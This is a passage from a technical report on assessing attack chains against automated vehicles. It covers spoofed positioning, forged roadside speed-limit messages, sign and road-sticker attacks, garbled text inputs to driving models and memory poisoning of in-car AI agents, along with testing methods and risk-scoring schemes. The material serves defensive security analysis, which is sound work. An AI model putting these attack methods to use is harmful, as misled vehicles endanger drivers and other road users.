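These rates measure how often the car deviated, not how often it crashed. In two full simulations the car hit a barrier or a traffic sign, but nobody attacked a real car. Apollo was the only production-grade system tested. Two other fusion programs were easier to mislead, but they were already off by more than a metre without an attack, so their results are weak evidence about commercial cars. The attacker also has to follow the target and track its position accurately.

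An independent check can stop the growth early. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the estimated position with lane markings seen by a camera, which Apollo's filter does not use. On recorded drives, the check caught every attack before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. It cannot work without lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack starts reached their goal where there were none. It would be difficult for an attacker to target an unmarked junction because they cannot choose when the filter becomes uncertain.

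After an alarm, the car stops in its lane. This prevents it from drifting off the road but can leave it stationary in fast traffic, which is another unsafe outcome and needs its own chain. The study also assumes that the attacker does not falsify the GPS signal and the lane markings together. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes a broader comparison between the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions and the one detected by the cameras and other sensors.

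### Planners that learn by imitation

Many learned planners copy recorded human driving. A small mistake can take such a planner into a situation that the human driver never reached, where it has no examples to copy and may make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a standard bound on the result:

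extra cost ≤ *T*²*ε*

*T* is the number of decisions in a drive, and *ε* is the probability that the planner's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert encounters. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. *T* is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, with probability *ε* each time, and can then spoil up to *T* steps.

With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound, but the cost can never exceed *T*, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states.

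The bound describes the worst case, in which the planner never recovers. Some artificial problems reach this bound, but it does not predict how a particular car will drive. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a total cost of at most *u*, and *ε* is the error rate in the situations the planner itself reaches, the bound becomes *uTε*. With *u* = 5 and the other values unchanged, the bound is 0.5 instead of 10.

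To achieve a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger. The planner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, the planner trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. The improvement depends on the car being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

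Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that ordinary imitation can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth without DAgger by using a different training objective, the logarithmic loss. This holds when the expert is deterministic, the model can represent the expert, and the model uses the same rule at every step. If the model learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic term can return.

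Steering and braking are continuous, however, and a model can rarely match a steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances. Their result covers smooth, deterministic planners that learn only from expert recordings. Planners that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth in the paper's examples, and sufficiently varied expert data can also prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies.

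Training on a planner's own mistakes has helped recent driving models. In simulation, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reduced by 45 per cent the share of moments when a collision was less than about a tenth of a second away. Gao and colleagues started with Openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for junctions. Its success rate on turns rose from 19 to 51 per cent after training on human driving, and to 76 per cent after DAgger in the simulator. Without the examples from the model's own driving, the rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

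This theory does not account for an attacker. A low *ε* means that the planner rarely makes the first mistake, but a distortion can cause that mistake. Safety then depends on how well the planner recovers, which ordinary driving scores may not reveal. When Gao and colleagues trained their model further on deliberate pushes, it recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, while a model trained equally long without them recovered from 14. But their model got no better at ordinary turns, and in one simulator its pass rate on them was 17 percentage points lower.

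The extra training also made the planner depend more on its route input. When the researchers shifted the route by 1.75 metres, the planned path moved by 38 per cent of that distance, about twice as far as with the comparison model. A defence against one error can therefore raise the gain for another, in this case a false route. Training with deliberately inaccurate routes removed the difference between the two models.

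### Signs of a wrong calculation

The most common mistake is to multiply probabilities as if the links were independent. Suppose two checks each miss a forged speed limit 10 per cent of the time. Both miss it 1 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they use the same outdated map and always fail together. An analyst should therefore look for anything that several links share, such as a map, a sensor, the weather or the forged message.

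Dependence between stages can also make a chain less likely than the product of the stage probabilities. In the memory attacks, for example, wording that improved retrieval made the write to memory less likely to succeed.

A result is also suspect if it changes when the same chain is divided into more links. Ten links with a guessed probability of 0.8 each give 11 per cent, while ten at 0.95 give 60 per cent. People often avoid values close to 1, even for steps that almost always follow from the previous one, which makes a long chain look safer than it is. A low result for one chain also leaves out other routes to the same crash, which fault trees combine.

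Confusing units causes simpler errors. A detector's failure rate per frame is different from its failure rate per approach, as the calculations for sign memory showed. An expected number of crashes is also different from a probability. In the roadworks example, 200 exposures give an expected 1.44 crashes, but the probability of at least one crash is about 76 per cent.

A calculation can also miss the danger, even if every probability is correct, when it ignores how errors accumulate. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, call for tests that measure cumulative deviation as well as single wrong classifications. They also describe attacks on an agent's reasoning and control as hypotheses that still need systematic testing. For attack chains that pass through such agents, a result like 0.0072 is far more precise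 than the evidence supports, so it would be more honest to give a range.

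## Testing a chain

The roadworks calculation used invented probabilities. To replace them with measurements, an analyst has to test the links separately and then the whole chain:

1. Run the car several times without the distortion and record the output of every stage. In the roadworks example, these outputs are the speed limit the planner uses, the target speed, the safety check's decision, the braking and the gap to the car behind.
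2. Put an error into one stage, leave everything else unchanged, and record what each later stage does.
3. Do the same at the other stages, with errors like those that the earlier stages really produce. In the roadworks example, the braking test should start from the target speed the agent actually chose, not from the false limit.
4. Start from the distortion itself and run the whole chain in closed loop.

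The closed-loop run is necessary because links that hold separately may not hold together, as the stop-sign experiments showed. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, also gives timing, correlated errors and feedback as reasons component results may not carry over to the whole system.

### Injecting and repairing errors

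*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a tool that overwrites an output of one driving module at a chosen moment, either once or several times in a row. An analyst can vary the duration to find how long an error must last before the car reacts. Many perception tests cannot measure this because, as *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes, they examine perception in isolation from planning and control.

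Injecting an error tests whether it is enough to cause an effect. The analyst can test whether the effect depends on that error by leaving the attack running and restoring the correct value at one stage. The table shows both methods applied to the planner's speed limit.

| Run | Message | Limit the planner uses | Meaning if the car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | None | 80 km/h | Something other than the attack causes the braking |
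| Injection | None | Set to 40 km/h | A false limit is enough to cause it |
| Repair | Forged | Reset to 80 km/h | The message also works by another route |
| Whole chain | Forged | Whatever the planner adopts | The chain holds as far as the braking |

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used repair to explain why a small robot car crashed and left its lane when nobody was attacking it. The car failed in four of eight runs when it detected obstacles with its own depth sensor, but completed all eight runs when the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions. If the repair had made no difference, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance that all four failures fell in the unrepaired runs, so perception was probably the cause.

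The replacement value has to be chosen with care. In *MoDitector* (2025), correct outputs prevented 89 per cent of the failures attributed to perception and the same share of those attributed to prediction. The paper attributes the rest to later modules, which can still make unsafe decisions with correct input. For planning and control, the replacement was immediate braking. This prevented 100 per cent of the failures attributed to those modules, but immediate braking would prevent many crashes whatever their cause. In the roadworks example, it would produce the outcome the test is meant to detect.

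Repairing one stage at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the forged message changes both the planner's limit and the car's map, and either change is enough to make the car brake. If an analyst resets only one, the car still brakes, so each change looks harmless when tested alone. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that current tools look for a single most likely cause, so an analyst should also try combinations of repairs.

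Random variation between runs limits how precisely these methods can locate an error. The tool in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) identified the faulty component in every benchmark case with a real bug. But in one case with an injected fault, it picked a message close in time to the faulty one, possibly because no two runs were exactly alike.

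Testers can also change the car's surroundings. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the elements of a failing scenario that have to change for the system to pass. In the roadworks example, widening the gap to the following car might prevent the collision even if every error inside the first car remains.

### When a deviation counts as success

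Two closed-loop runs of the same scene can differ even without an attack, so a car that is half a metre off its path may only be showing ordinary variation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues, who garbled the text input of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, deal with this by measuring the excess deviation at each time step *t*:

Δₜ = *d*(*a*ₜ, *r*ₜ) − *d*(*u*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the position of the car under attack, *u*ₜ is its position in the undisturbed run, *r*ₜ is its position in the recording of a real drive, and *d* is the distance between two positions. If the attacked car is 1.1 metres from the recorded position and the undisturbed car is 0.9 metres from it, the excess is 0.2 metres.

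The excess also has to last. The attack succeeds if there is some window *W* of at least *w* consecutive steps for which

average of Δₜ over *W* > *δ*

The default threshold *δ* is 0.5 metres and the default window is four steps.

Without the subtraction, a model that always drives a metre away from the recorded path would make every attack look successful. Without the window, a glitch in a single step would count. Averaging over a whole 20-second run, on the other hand, could hide a dangerous one-second swerve.

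A large enough glitch can still satisfy this formula, since excesses of 0, 0, 0 and 2.4 metres average 0.6. In their sensitivity tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues instead require every step in the window to exceed the threshold. Lengthening the window from one step to 11 lowered the attack success rate for Alpamayo 1 only from 76 to 68 per cent, so most of the deviations lasted. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 3 metres lowered the rate much more, from 72 to 32 per cent.

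The window mattered more for the model's written explanations. They changed in 98 per cent of clips when the change had to last only one step, but in 50 per cent when it had to last 11.

The subtraction removes only the variation present in one undisturbed run. An analyst can check whether that is enough by applying the criterion to pairs of undisturbed runs. If 30 per cent of these pairs count as successes, a 30 per cent success rate under attack is not evidence that the attack works. The formula also ignores direction. If the undisturbed car is a metre to the left of the recorded path and the attacked car is a metre to the right, the excess is zero even though the cars are two metres apart.

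The test record should also list unsafe outcomes, such as collisions and road departures, separately from deviations. A vehicle can leave the road without meeting the trajectory criterion shortly beforehand, as Alpamayo 1 did in six clips. For the roadworks message, the analyst could measure loss of speed compared with the undisturbed run instead of distance from the path, and separately record whether the braking exceeded 3 metres per second squared.

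### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a success | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
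| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The sign-hiding tests on commercial cars used three runs per combination, which is weak evidence of how often an attack works. A combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate above 50 per cent, and one that succeeded in all three could have a rate as low as 37 per cent.

Rare outcomes require many more runs. With the invented crash probability of 0.0072 for the roadworks example, an analyst would need 415 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. Testing the last link separately, by starting every run with the car already braking hard, would raise the crash probability to 0.02 and reduce the number of runs needed to 149. The braking in those runs would have to match the braking that the forged message causes.

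These limits assume independent runs. If a simulator gives exactly the same result every time, 30 repetitions count as one run. Thirty approaches to one sign in the same light are not fully independent either, and they provide little evidence about other signs. Repetition also doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator's model of the car, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out.

### Misleading results

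Several common mistakes can make a chain look stronger or weaker than it is:

- Counting ordinary drift as success. The remedy is to compare attacked runs with undisturbed ones, as above, in the same simulator and with the same settings.
- Reporting the best of many attempts as if it were one. If a garbled text has a 2 per cent chance of changing the path, the chance that at least one of 100 versions does so is 87 per cent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore describe their open-loop results, which came from such a search, as an upper bound. A best-of-100 figure is suitable only for an attacker who can try 100 versions and see the results. For a fair comparison, the undisturbed input should also get 100 attempts.
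- Leaving out tracking or memory. A simulator that passes each frame's detections straight to the planner can make hiding a sign look too easy and a fake sign look too harmless.
- Using traffic that cannot react, such as a following car that never brakes.
- Calling a test "real-world" when no automated car took part. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers from their survey because the researchers had only mounted a camera on a car and photographed signs and surroundings.

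### What each platform can establish

| Platform | What a test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether a distortion changes a stage's output on real sensor data | How the car's response would change its later inputs |
| Simulator | Whether the whole chain works in a model of the car and traffic | Whether the model matches the real car and traffic |
| Small vehicle | Whether the effect survives real sensors, motors and delays | Whether it occurs at the speed and weight of a road car |
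| Test track | Whether a full-size car behaves unsafely in a controlled setting | How ordinary traffic would respond |
| Commercial car | Whether a product on sale resists the attack | Which stage stopped a failed attack |

Developers usually move from simulation to closed tracks and then to public roads, according to *Mind the Gap!* (2021). Research on attacks seldom reaches public roads. Most of the 21 studies in the survey by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used simulators, which are cheaper, safer, and record more of what happens inside the car. Few studies investigate why some model errors don't affect the vehicle, although a simulator that records every stage is well suited to that question.

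Such tests are easier in AlpaSim, the open-source NVIDIA simulator in which Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran their 50 closed-loop clips. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim handles the camera images, the driving model and the vehicle physics as separate services. An analyst can therefore replace one without changing the others, even when the driving model is end-to-end.

AlpaSim would need changes before it could test the roadworks chain. *Argus* (2026), which describes the set-up of AlpaSim's 2026 challenge, reports that the simulator gives the driving model a map and a route but no speed limit. The other road users replay their recorded movements, so the car behind would not brake. The scenes last about 20 seconds on one track of the challenge and 5.5 on the other, and the car has to stay within 4 metres of the recorded path because the reconstructed images are unreliable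 farther away. These limits also make the simulator unsuitable for studying errors that build up over minutes or carry a car far off the road.

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers more types of platform, linking the CARLA simulator to two laboratory robots and to commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. It can record brain activity, eye movements and every time the driver takes over. The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car, so a nervous driver could make a robust car look vulnerable. Liu and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and do not report how often its simulated and physical results agree.

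An analyst can also combine platforms, as the 2023 stop-sign study did when it fed detection rates from a real road into a simulator. This gives physical evidence for the perception link without putting a car at risk, but the results for later links still depend on the simulated car.

### How well simulation matches reality

A simulator can miss a failure that happens on the road or produce one that does not. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco found both errors when they ran matched tests with their small car on indoor tracks. They compared a full simulation with two hybrids. In the first, the real car moved while its software received simulated sensor data. In the second, the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or lane departure.

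| Software and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensor data, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

No version failed on an easier course. Matching results in easy conditions are therefore poor evidence that the versions will agree in the difficult conditions an attacker would look for.

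The simulated images probably caused most of the disagreement for the end-to-end software, which had learned from real camera images. Using the real car's motion with simulated images did not help. The simulated motion was also inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent farther than the real one, and its left turns were 45 per cent tighter.

Adding virtual obstacles to real images gave the best match, but it would not fully test an altered road sign. If the sign is virtual, the test leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and the camera lens, any of which might spoil the pattern. The experiment also used one small car, a simulator without photorealistic images, and at most eight runs per condition, so its disagreement rates do not apply directly to road vehicles. None of the runs involved an attack, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues still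 list the transfer of attacks from simulators to the real world as future work.

Wider evidence is limited. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 132 compared simulated and real results directly or in matched tests. Only 34 of the 235 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. More realistic images may not change how a car drives, but a small timing error can determine whether it brakes in time.

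The reviewers therefore call for paired simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail. An overall agreement rate can hide the dangerous errors, in which a test passes in simulation but fails physically. A simulator that matches the physical result in 95 of 100 tests is still useless for finding attacks if the five it misses are the only real failures.

Official approval of a simulator may not cover the link in the attack chain being tested. The virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, requires physical checks but allows idealised perception. A car could pass such a test even if a patch on a stop sign would fool its camera.

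## Scoring and ranking chains

A carmaker can have a hundred or more possible attacks to consider, and testing one whole chain takes many runs, so engineers score attacks to decide which to examine first.

### Impact and feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 bases risk on two ratings, impact and attack feasibility. Impact is how bad the damage would be, and analysts rate it separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes that the safety scale corresponds to the one in ISO 26262. Attack feasibility is how easily an attacker could complete the attack path. Yang and colleagues use the standard's example matrix, which combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

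| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. It gives three example methods, which Breier and Hou compare in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*:

- The attack-vector method considers only the access an attacker needs. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent network, low with local access and very low with physical access.
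- The CVSS method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws. It multiplies weights for the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something.
- The attack-potential method adds points for time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

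### Scoring the roadworks message

Suppose a collision caused by the forged roadworks message counts as major impact. The attacker uses short-range radio, which is an adjacent vector, so the attack-vector method gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 3. The CVSS score is about 2.8 if the analyst considers the attack simple and 1.6 if the analyst considers it complex. Both scores are above 1.05, the upper limit for "very low".

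The attack-potential result depends on whether the attacker can pass as a trusted sender, which Eslami and Yu did not test. The points below follow the standard's example scale, but the level chosen for each factor is an assumption.

| Factor | Car accepts unauthenticated messages | Attacker must first obtain a trusted sender's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 |
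| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total and feasibility | 9, high | 31, very low |
| Risk value | 4 | 1 |

The points for time also jump sharply, from 4 for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes up to six months. If the other factors add up to 8, a four-week attack scores 12, which is high feasibility, while a five-week attack scores 25, which is very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives only 10 points for up to six months, so the five-week attack would score 18, in the middle of the scale.

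### From steps to chains

An analyst cannot work out a path's feasibility from the ratings of its steps. Yang and colleagues' tool, DefenseWeaver, takes the highest score for each of five factors across the path's steps and adds them. Suppose one step takes up to six months but needs no special skill or equipment. It gets 17 points, which is medium feasibility. Another step takes a day but needs an expert with specialised equipment, so it gets 10 points, which is high feasibility. The whole path gets 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total is 27, which is very low feasibility.

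The rule can also make a long attack look too easy. Five consecutive one-month steps get 4 points for time, the same as a single one-month step, but the attack takes five months and should get 17.

A more basic problem is that feasibility covers only the attack path, which in the roadworks example ends when the car accepts the message. The later links fall under the damage scenario, and the impact rating describes how bad the damage is if it happens. If the message is easy to forge, the risk value is therefore 4 whether the car behind crashes one time in 50 or one time in 5,000.

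When several paths lead to the same threat, the threat gets the rating of the easiest path in the standard's example. Breier and Hou add a test for whether a harder path matters. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder in any of the five factors. For example, an attacker who already controls the car's internal network can command the brakes directly, so a chain in which that attacker plants a false speed limit adds no risk. This comparison needs no point values, but analysts have to repeat it after engineers close the easier path.

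### Attacks that need physical access

Breier and Hou found that two of the three methods rate every path that needs physical access as very low, whatever the car's design. The attack-vector method does this by definition. In the CVSS method, the weight for physical access is 0.20 and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556, so the score cannot exceed

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91

which is below the limit of 1.05. An open debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested secure chip.

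The attack-potential method can distinguish these two, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what others have published. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check on a software update. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, who has to develop the method. For someone who copies the published method, it scores 11 (high) on their own unit, 15 (medium) in a workshop, and 21 (low) with brief access to a stranger's car. If the impact is major, its risk value ranges from 1 to 4 across these cases.

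It is unclear how the attack-vector and CVSS methods should treat a patch on a stop sign, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. An analyst who classes this as physical access will give the attack a very low rating, even if the attacker needs only a few minutes at an unguarded junction.

Companies also have trouble applying the ratings consistently. Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, report that as a parts supplier they had difficulty rating feasibility realistically and consistently. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, describe similar problems, drawing on project work and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies.

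An attacker's effort may not fit on a single scale. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, attacked a road-sign classifier by altering half of its training images, which cut its accuracy from 94 to 6 per cent. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9 per cent of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no consistent way to combine these figures, so they report them separately. None of them measures how hard it would be to get access to half of a carmaker's training images, which is probably the main obstacle.

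### Eslami and Yu's severity tables

Eslami and Yu score severity instead of risk. They take 15 threats from an industry list for AI agents and rate each on four dimensions: safety impact, how hard the attack is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals. Each rating is low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). They then add the four ratings, and a total of 4 to 7 counts as low severity, 8 to 10 as medium, 11 to 13 as high and 14 to 16 as critical.

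They repeat this for six settings, which combine human-driven or automated cars with agents of low, medium or high capability (which they call "agency"). The table shows six of the 15 threats.

| Threat | Human-driven: low, medium, high agency | Automated: low, medium, high agency |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4, 9, 12 | 7*, 12, 15 |
| Identity spoofing | 6, 9, 11 | 8, 12, 14 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 7, 11, 13 | 9, 12, 16 |
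| Remote code execution | 6, 10, 13* | 10, 14, 16 |
| Human overload | 4, 8, 8 | 4, 7, 7 |
| Human manipulation | 7, 11, 12 | 7, 11, 12 |

The two totals with an asterisk appear not to match their ratings. The ratings for memory poisoning are medium, low, low and medium, which add up to 6, but the listed total is 7. The ratings for remote code execution are critical, high, critical and high, which add up to 14, but the listed total is 13. The same four ratings correctly give 14 for an automated car with medium agency. In each case, either a rating or the total is wrong. The error for remote code execution matters more because a total of 14 would make it the only critical threat in a human-driven car.

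Eslami and Yu conclude that automated operation makes every threat worse, regardless of agency, but their own tables contradict this. Of the 45 comparisons between human-driven and automated cars with the same agency, the threat rating rises in 37, stays the same in six and falls in two. Both falls are for human overload, in which the agents swamp the user with questions and alerts. Its rating drops from 8 to 7 at both medium and high agency. The lower ratings are plausible, since a passenger has fewer decisions to make than a driver, so the problem lies more with the general claim than with the ratings.

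Adding the ratings treats ranks as quantities, but ranks only put things in order, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. The step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from high to critical, so memory poisoning with a score of 15 is not necessarily almost four times as severe as memory poisoning with a score of 4.

This does not affect the order of the threats in these tables. With the two totals corrected, each total comes from only one mix of ratings. For example, 11 is always three highs and a medium. Any other increasing set of four numbers would therefore produce the same order, as long as all four dimensions used it.

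However, the method can rank threats badly. An attack that is easy to notice and over in seconds but kills someone could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is low severity. A hidden, lasting attack that only annoys the user could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, which is high.

The four ratings also tend to rise and fall together, and all four are the same in 34 of the 90 rows. For an automated car with medium agency, 10 of the 15 threats have a total of 12, so a carmaker cannot use the tables to choose among those ten.

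The totals also leave out likelihood. With high agency in an automated car, remote code execution and misaligned behaviour both get the maximum of 16, even though remote code execution requires an attacker to run a program through the agent's tools and misaligned behaviour can develop without an attacker.

Eslami and Yu base the ratings on their own judgement and give no criteria for telling medium from high. Some ratings are hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. For example, they rate the safety impact of memory poisoning as critical in the most advanced automated setting, yet they describe the resulting plans as physically safe, and in their experiment the planted memory only lowered target speeds.

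The tables also score individual threats, not chains, and give no rule for combining the scores. All four of Eslami and Yu's chains end in misaligned behaviour, so if each chain takes the score of its highest-scoring threat, all four get 16 in the most advanced automated setting. If the scores are added instead, the planted-memory chain gets 15 + 15 + 16 = 46, while the chain that starts with an invented detail gets 15 + 16 = 31. Adding therefore tends to rank longer chains higher, although each extra uncertain link makes a chain less likely to succeed.

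### When a score is still useful

Krisper says scoring tables are popular because they are simple and need little data. They also make a team consider every threat in every setting and record its judgements in a form that others can check.

A score can also shorten a long list of threats. Yang and colleagues rated 101 threat scenarios for one vehicle configuration and considered those with a risk value of 3 or more worth checking in penetration tests. By their count, 37 met that threshold. OWASP, which publishes software-security guidance, likewise presents its scoring system for AI agents as a way to prioritise responses to risks.

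Krisper would replace such tables with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty. That would avoid adding ranks together, but for most attack chains in vehicles the numbers would still be guesses. An analyst can use a score to choose which chains to examine, then keep a fuller record of those.

### A better record

The record should state the outcome, the evidence for each link, the weakest link and the uncertainty. In the roadworks example, where the evidence so far is thin, the outcome is that the automated car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared in response to a false speed limit and the car behind hits it.

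| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car accepts the forged message | None; Eslami and Yu gave the false limit directly to the agent |
| The planner adopts the limit and the safety check passes the plan | The agent lowered its target speed in four scenarios, with one reported result each and no conflicting road sign |
| The car brakes harder than the threshold | Calculation only |
| The car behind hits it | Calculation only |

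Breier and Hou propose giving a hardware component no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists. Depending on the risk, that evidence is either a summary of an evaluation or test results that the team can review. A description of the design is not enough. Applied to attack chains, the rule means giving each untested link a probability of 1, which assumes that the attack succeeds at that step.

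Ranking chains by their upper limits is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the probability of a whole chain cannot exceed that of any one link, given the links before it. Suppose an analyst runs 100 independent tests of the last link, with braking and traffic that match the attack, and sees no collision. The upper limit is then 3 per cent for both that link and the whole chain, even if nobody has tested the other links. The disadvantage is that poorly studied chains rise to the top of the list, so the ranking helps an analyst decide what to test next but does not show which chain will cause the most harm.

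"Weakest link" can mean the link least likely to hold or the one with the most uncertain probability, so the record should name both. With the invented values in the earlier roadworks example, both are the collision with the following car. They could differ in a chain that starts with a hidden stop sign, where good tests might show that the tracker usually stops the attack, but nobody knows how often the car's map includes the sign.

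The record should give the final probability as a range. For the roadworks example, the earlier assumptions gave 0.0007 to 0.03. If another chain's probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.004, the two ranges overlap and the analyst cannot tell which chain is more likely. Testing the most uncertain link may separate the ranges. If the second chain could kill a pedestrian and the first would probably only dent a bumper, the carmaker may want to deal with the second first, whichever is more likely.

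The record also needs a date and the software version, because new weaknesses and incidents can change both feasibility and impact, as Grimm and colleagues point out. Even a short record takes far longer to produce than a score, so a carmaker with a hundred chains will probably keep full records only for those that score above a threshold. It should also examine a few low-scoring chains at random, since a faulty score could otherwise leave a dangerous chain unexamined indefinitely.

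## Comparison with kill chains and fault trees

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, the ordered steps an attacker must complete. Safety engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Most carmakers probably employ people who know at least one of these methods, so an analyst should know how much of the forged roadworks message they already explain.

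### The seven steps of an intrusion

The kill chain comes from US military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it to computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were dealing with well-resourced groups that repeatedly attacked the same organisations. The table applies their seven steps to the roadworks message.

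| Step | Attack on a computer network | Roadworks message |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker researches and selects targets | The attacker finds a road where cars act on roadside speed limits |
| Weaponisation | The attacker combines an exploit with remote-access software | The attacker prepares the false message |
| Delivery | The attacker sends it, for example by email | The attacker transmits it to passing cars |
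| Exploitation | The attacker's code starts to run | The car accepts the message, but no attacker code runs |
| Installation | The code installs itself so that the attacker can stay | None |
| Command and control | The attacker opens a channel to direct the computer | None |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker steals or damages data | The planner lowers the target speed, the safety check passes the plan, the car brakes, and the car behind hits it |

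The kill chain orders the attacker's work sensibly, but its last step covers almost the whole attack chain. It also assumes an intrusion, which Hutchins and colleagues define as breaching a trusted boundary, establishing a presence inside and acting from there. Neither the sender of the roadworks message nor someone who alters a road sign ever has a presence inside the car.

*Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (Jing, 2025) describes a real attack of this kind. Small stickers on the road made the lane-detection software of a Tesla Model S report a lane that did not exist, and in auto-steer mode the car steered towards oncoming traffic. The preparation was extensive because the researchers had to study the software of a car of the same model, but they did not have to break into the car they were attacking. In a kill chain, their preparation would be several steps and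 the car's mistake would be one.

The kill chain is more useful for choosing defences. An attacker has to complete every step, so stopping one is enough. For each step, Hutchins and colleagues list measures that could detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack, which makes gaps easy to see. In their illustrative example, defenders block an attack in December and discover an unknown exploit in it. The attacker returns in March with the same exploit but a new method of delivery, and a measure the defenders already have in place stops it. A carmaker that kept records of forged roadside messages could similarly look for features that an attacker had reused.

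Investigators also use the kill chain to reason backwards. If they detect an intrusion at one step, they can assume that the earlier steps succeeded. They can't make the same inference from a false speed limit, because it can also reach the planner without an attacker.

### A threat matrix for vehicles

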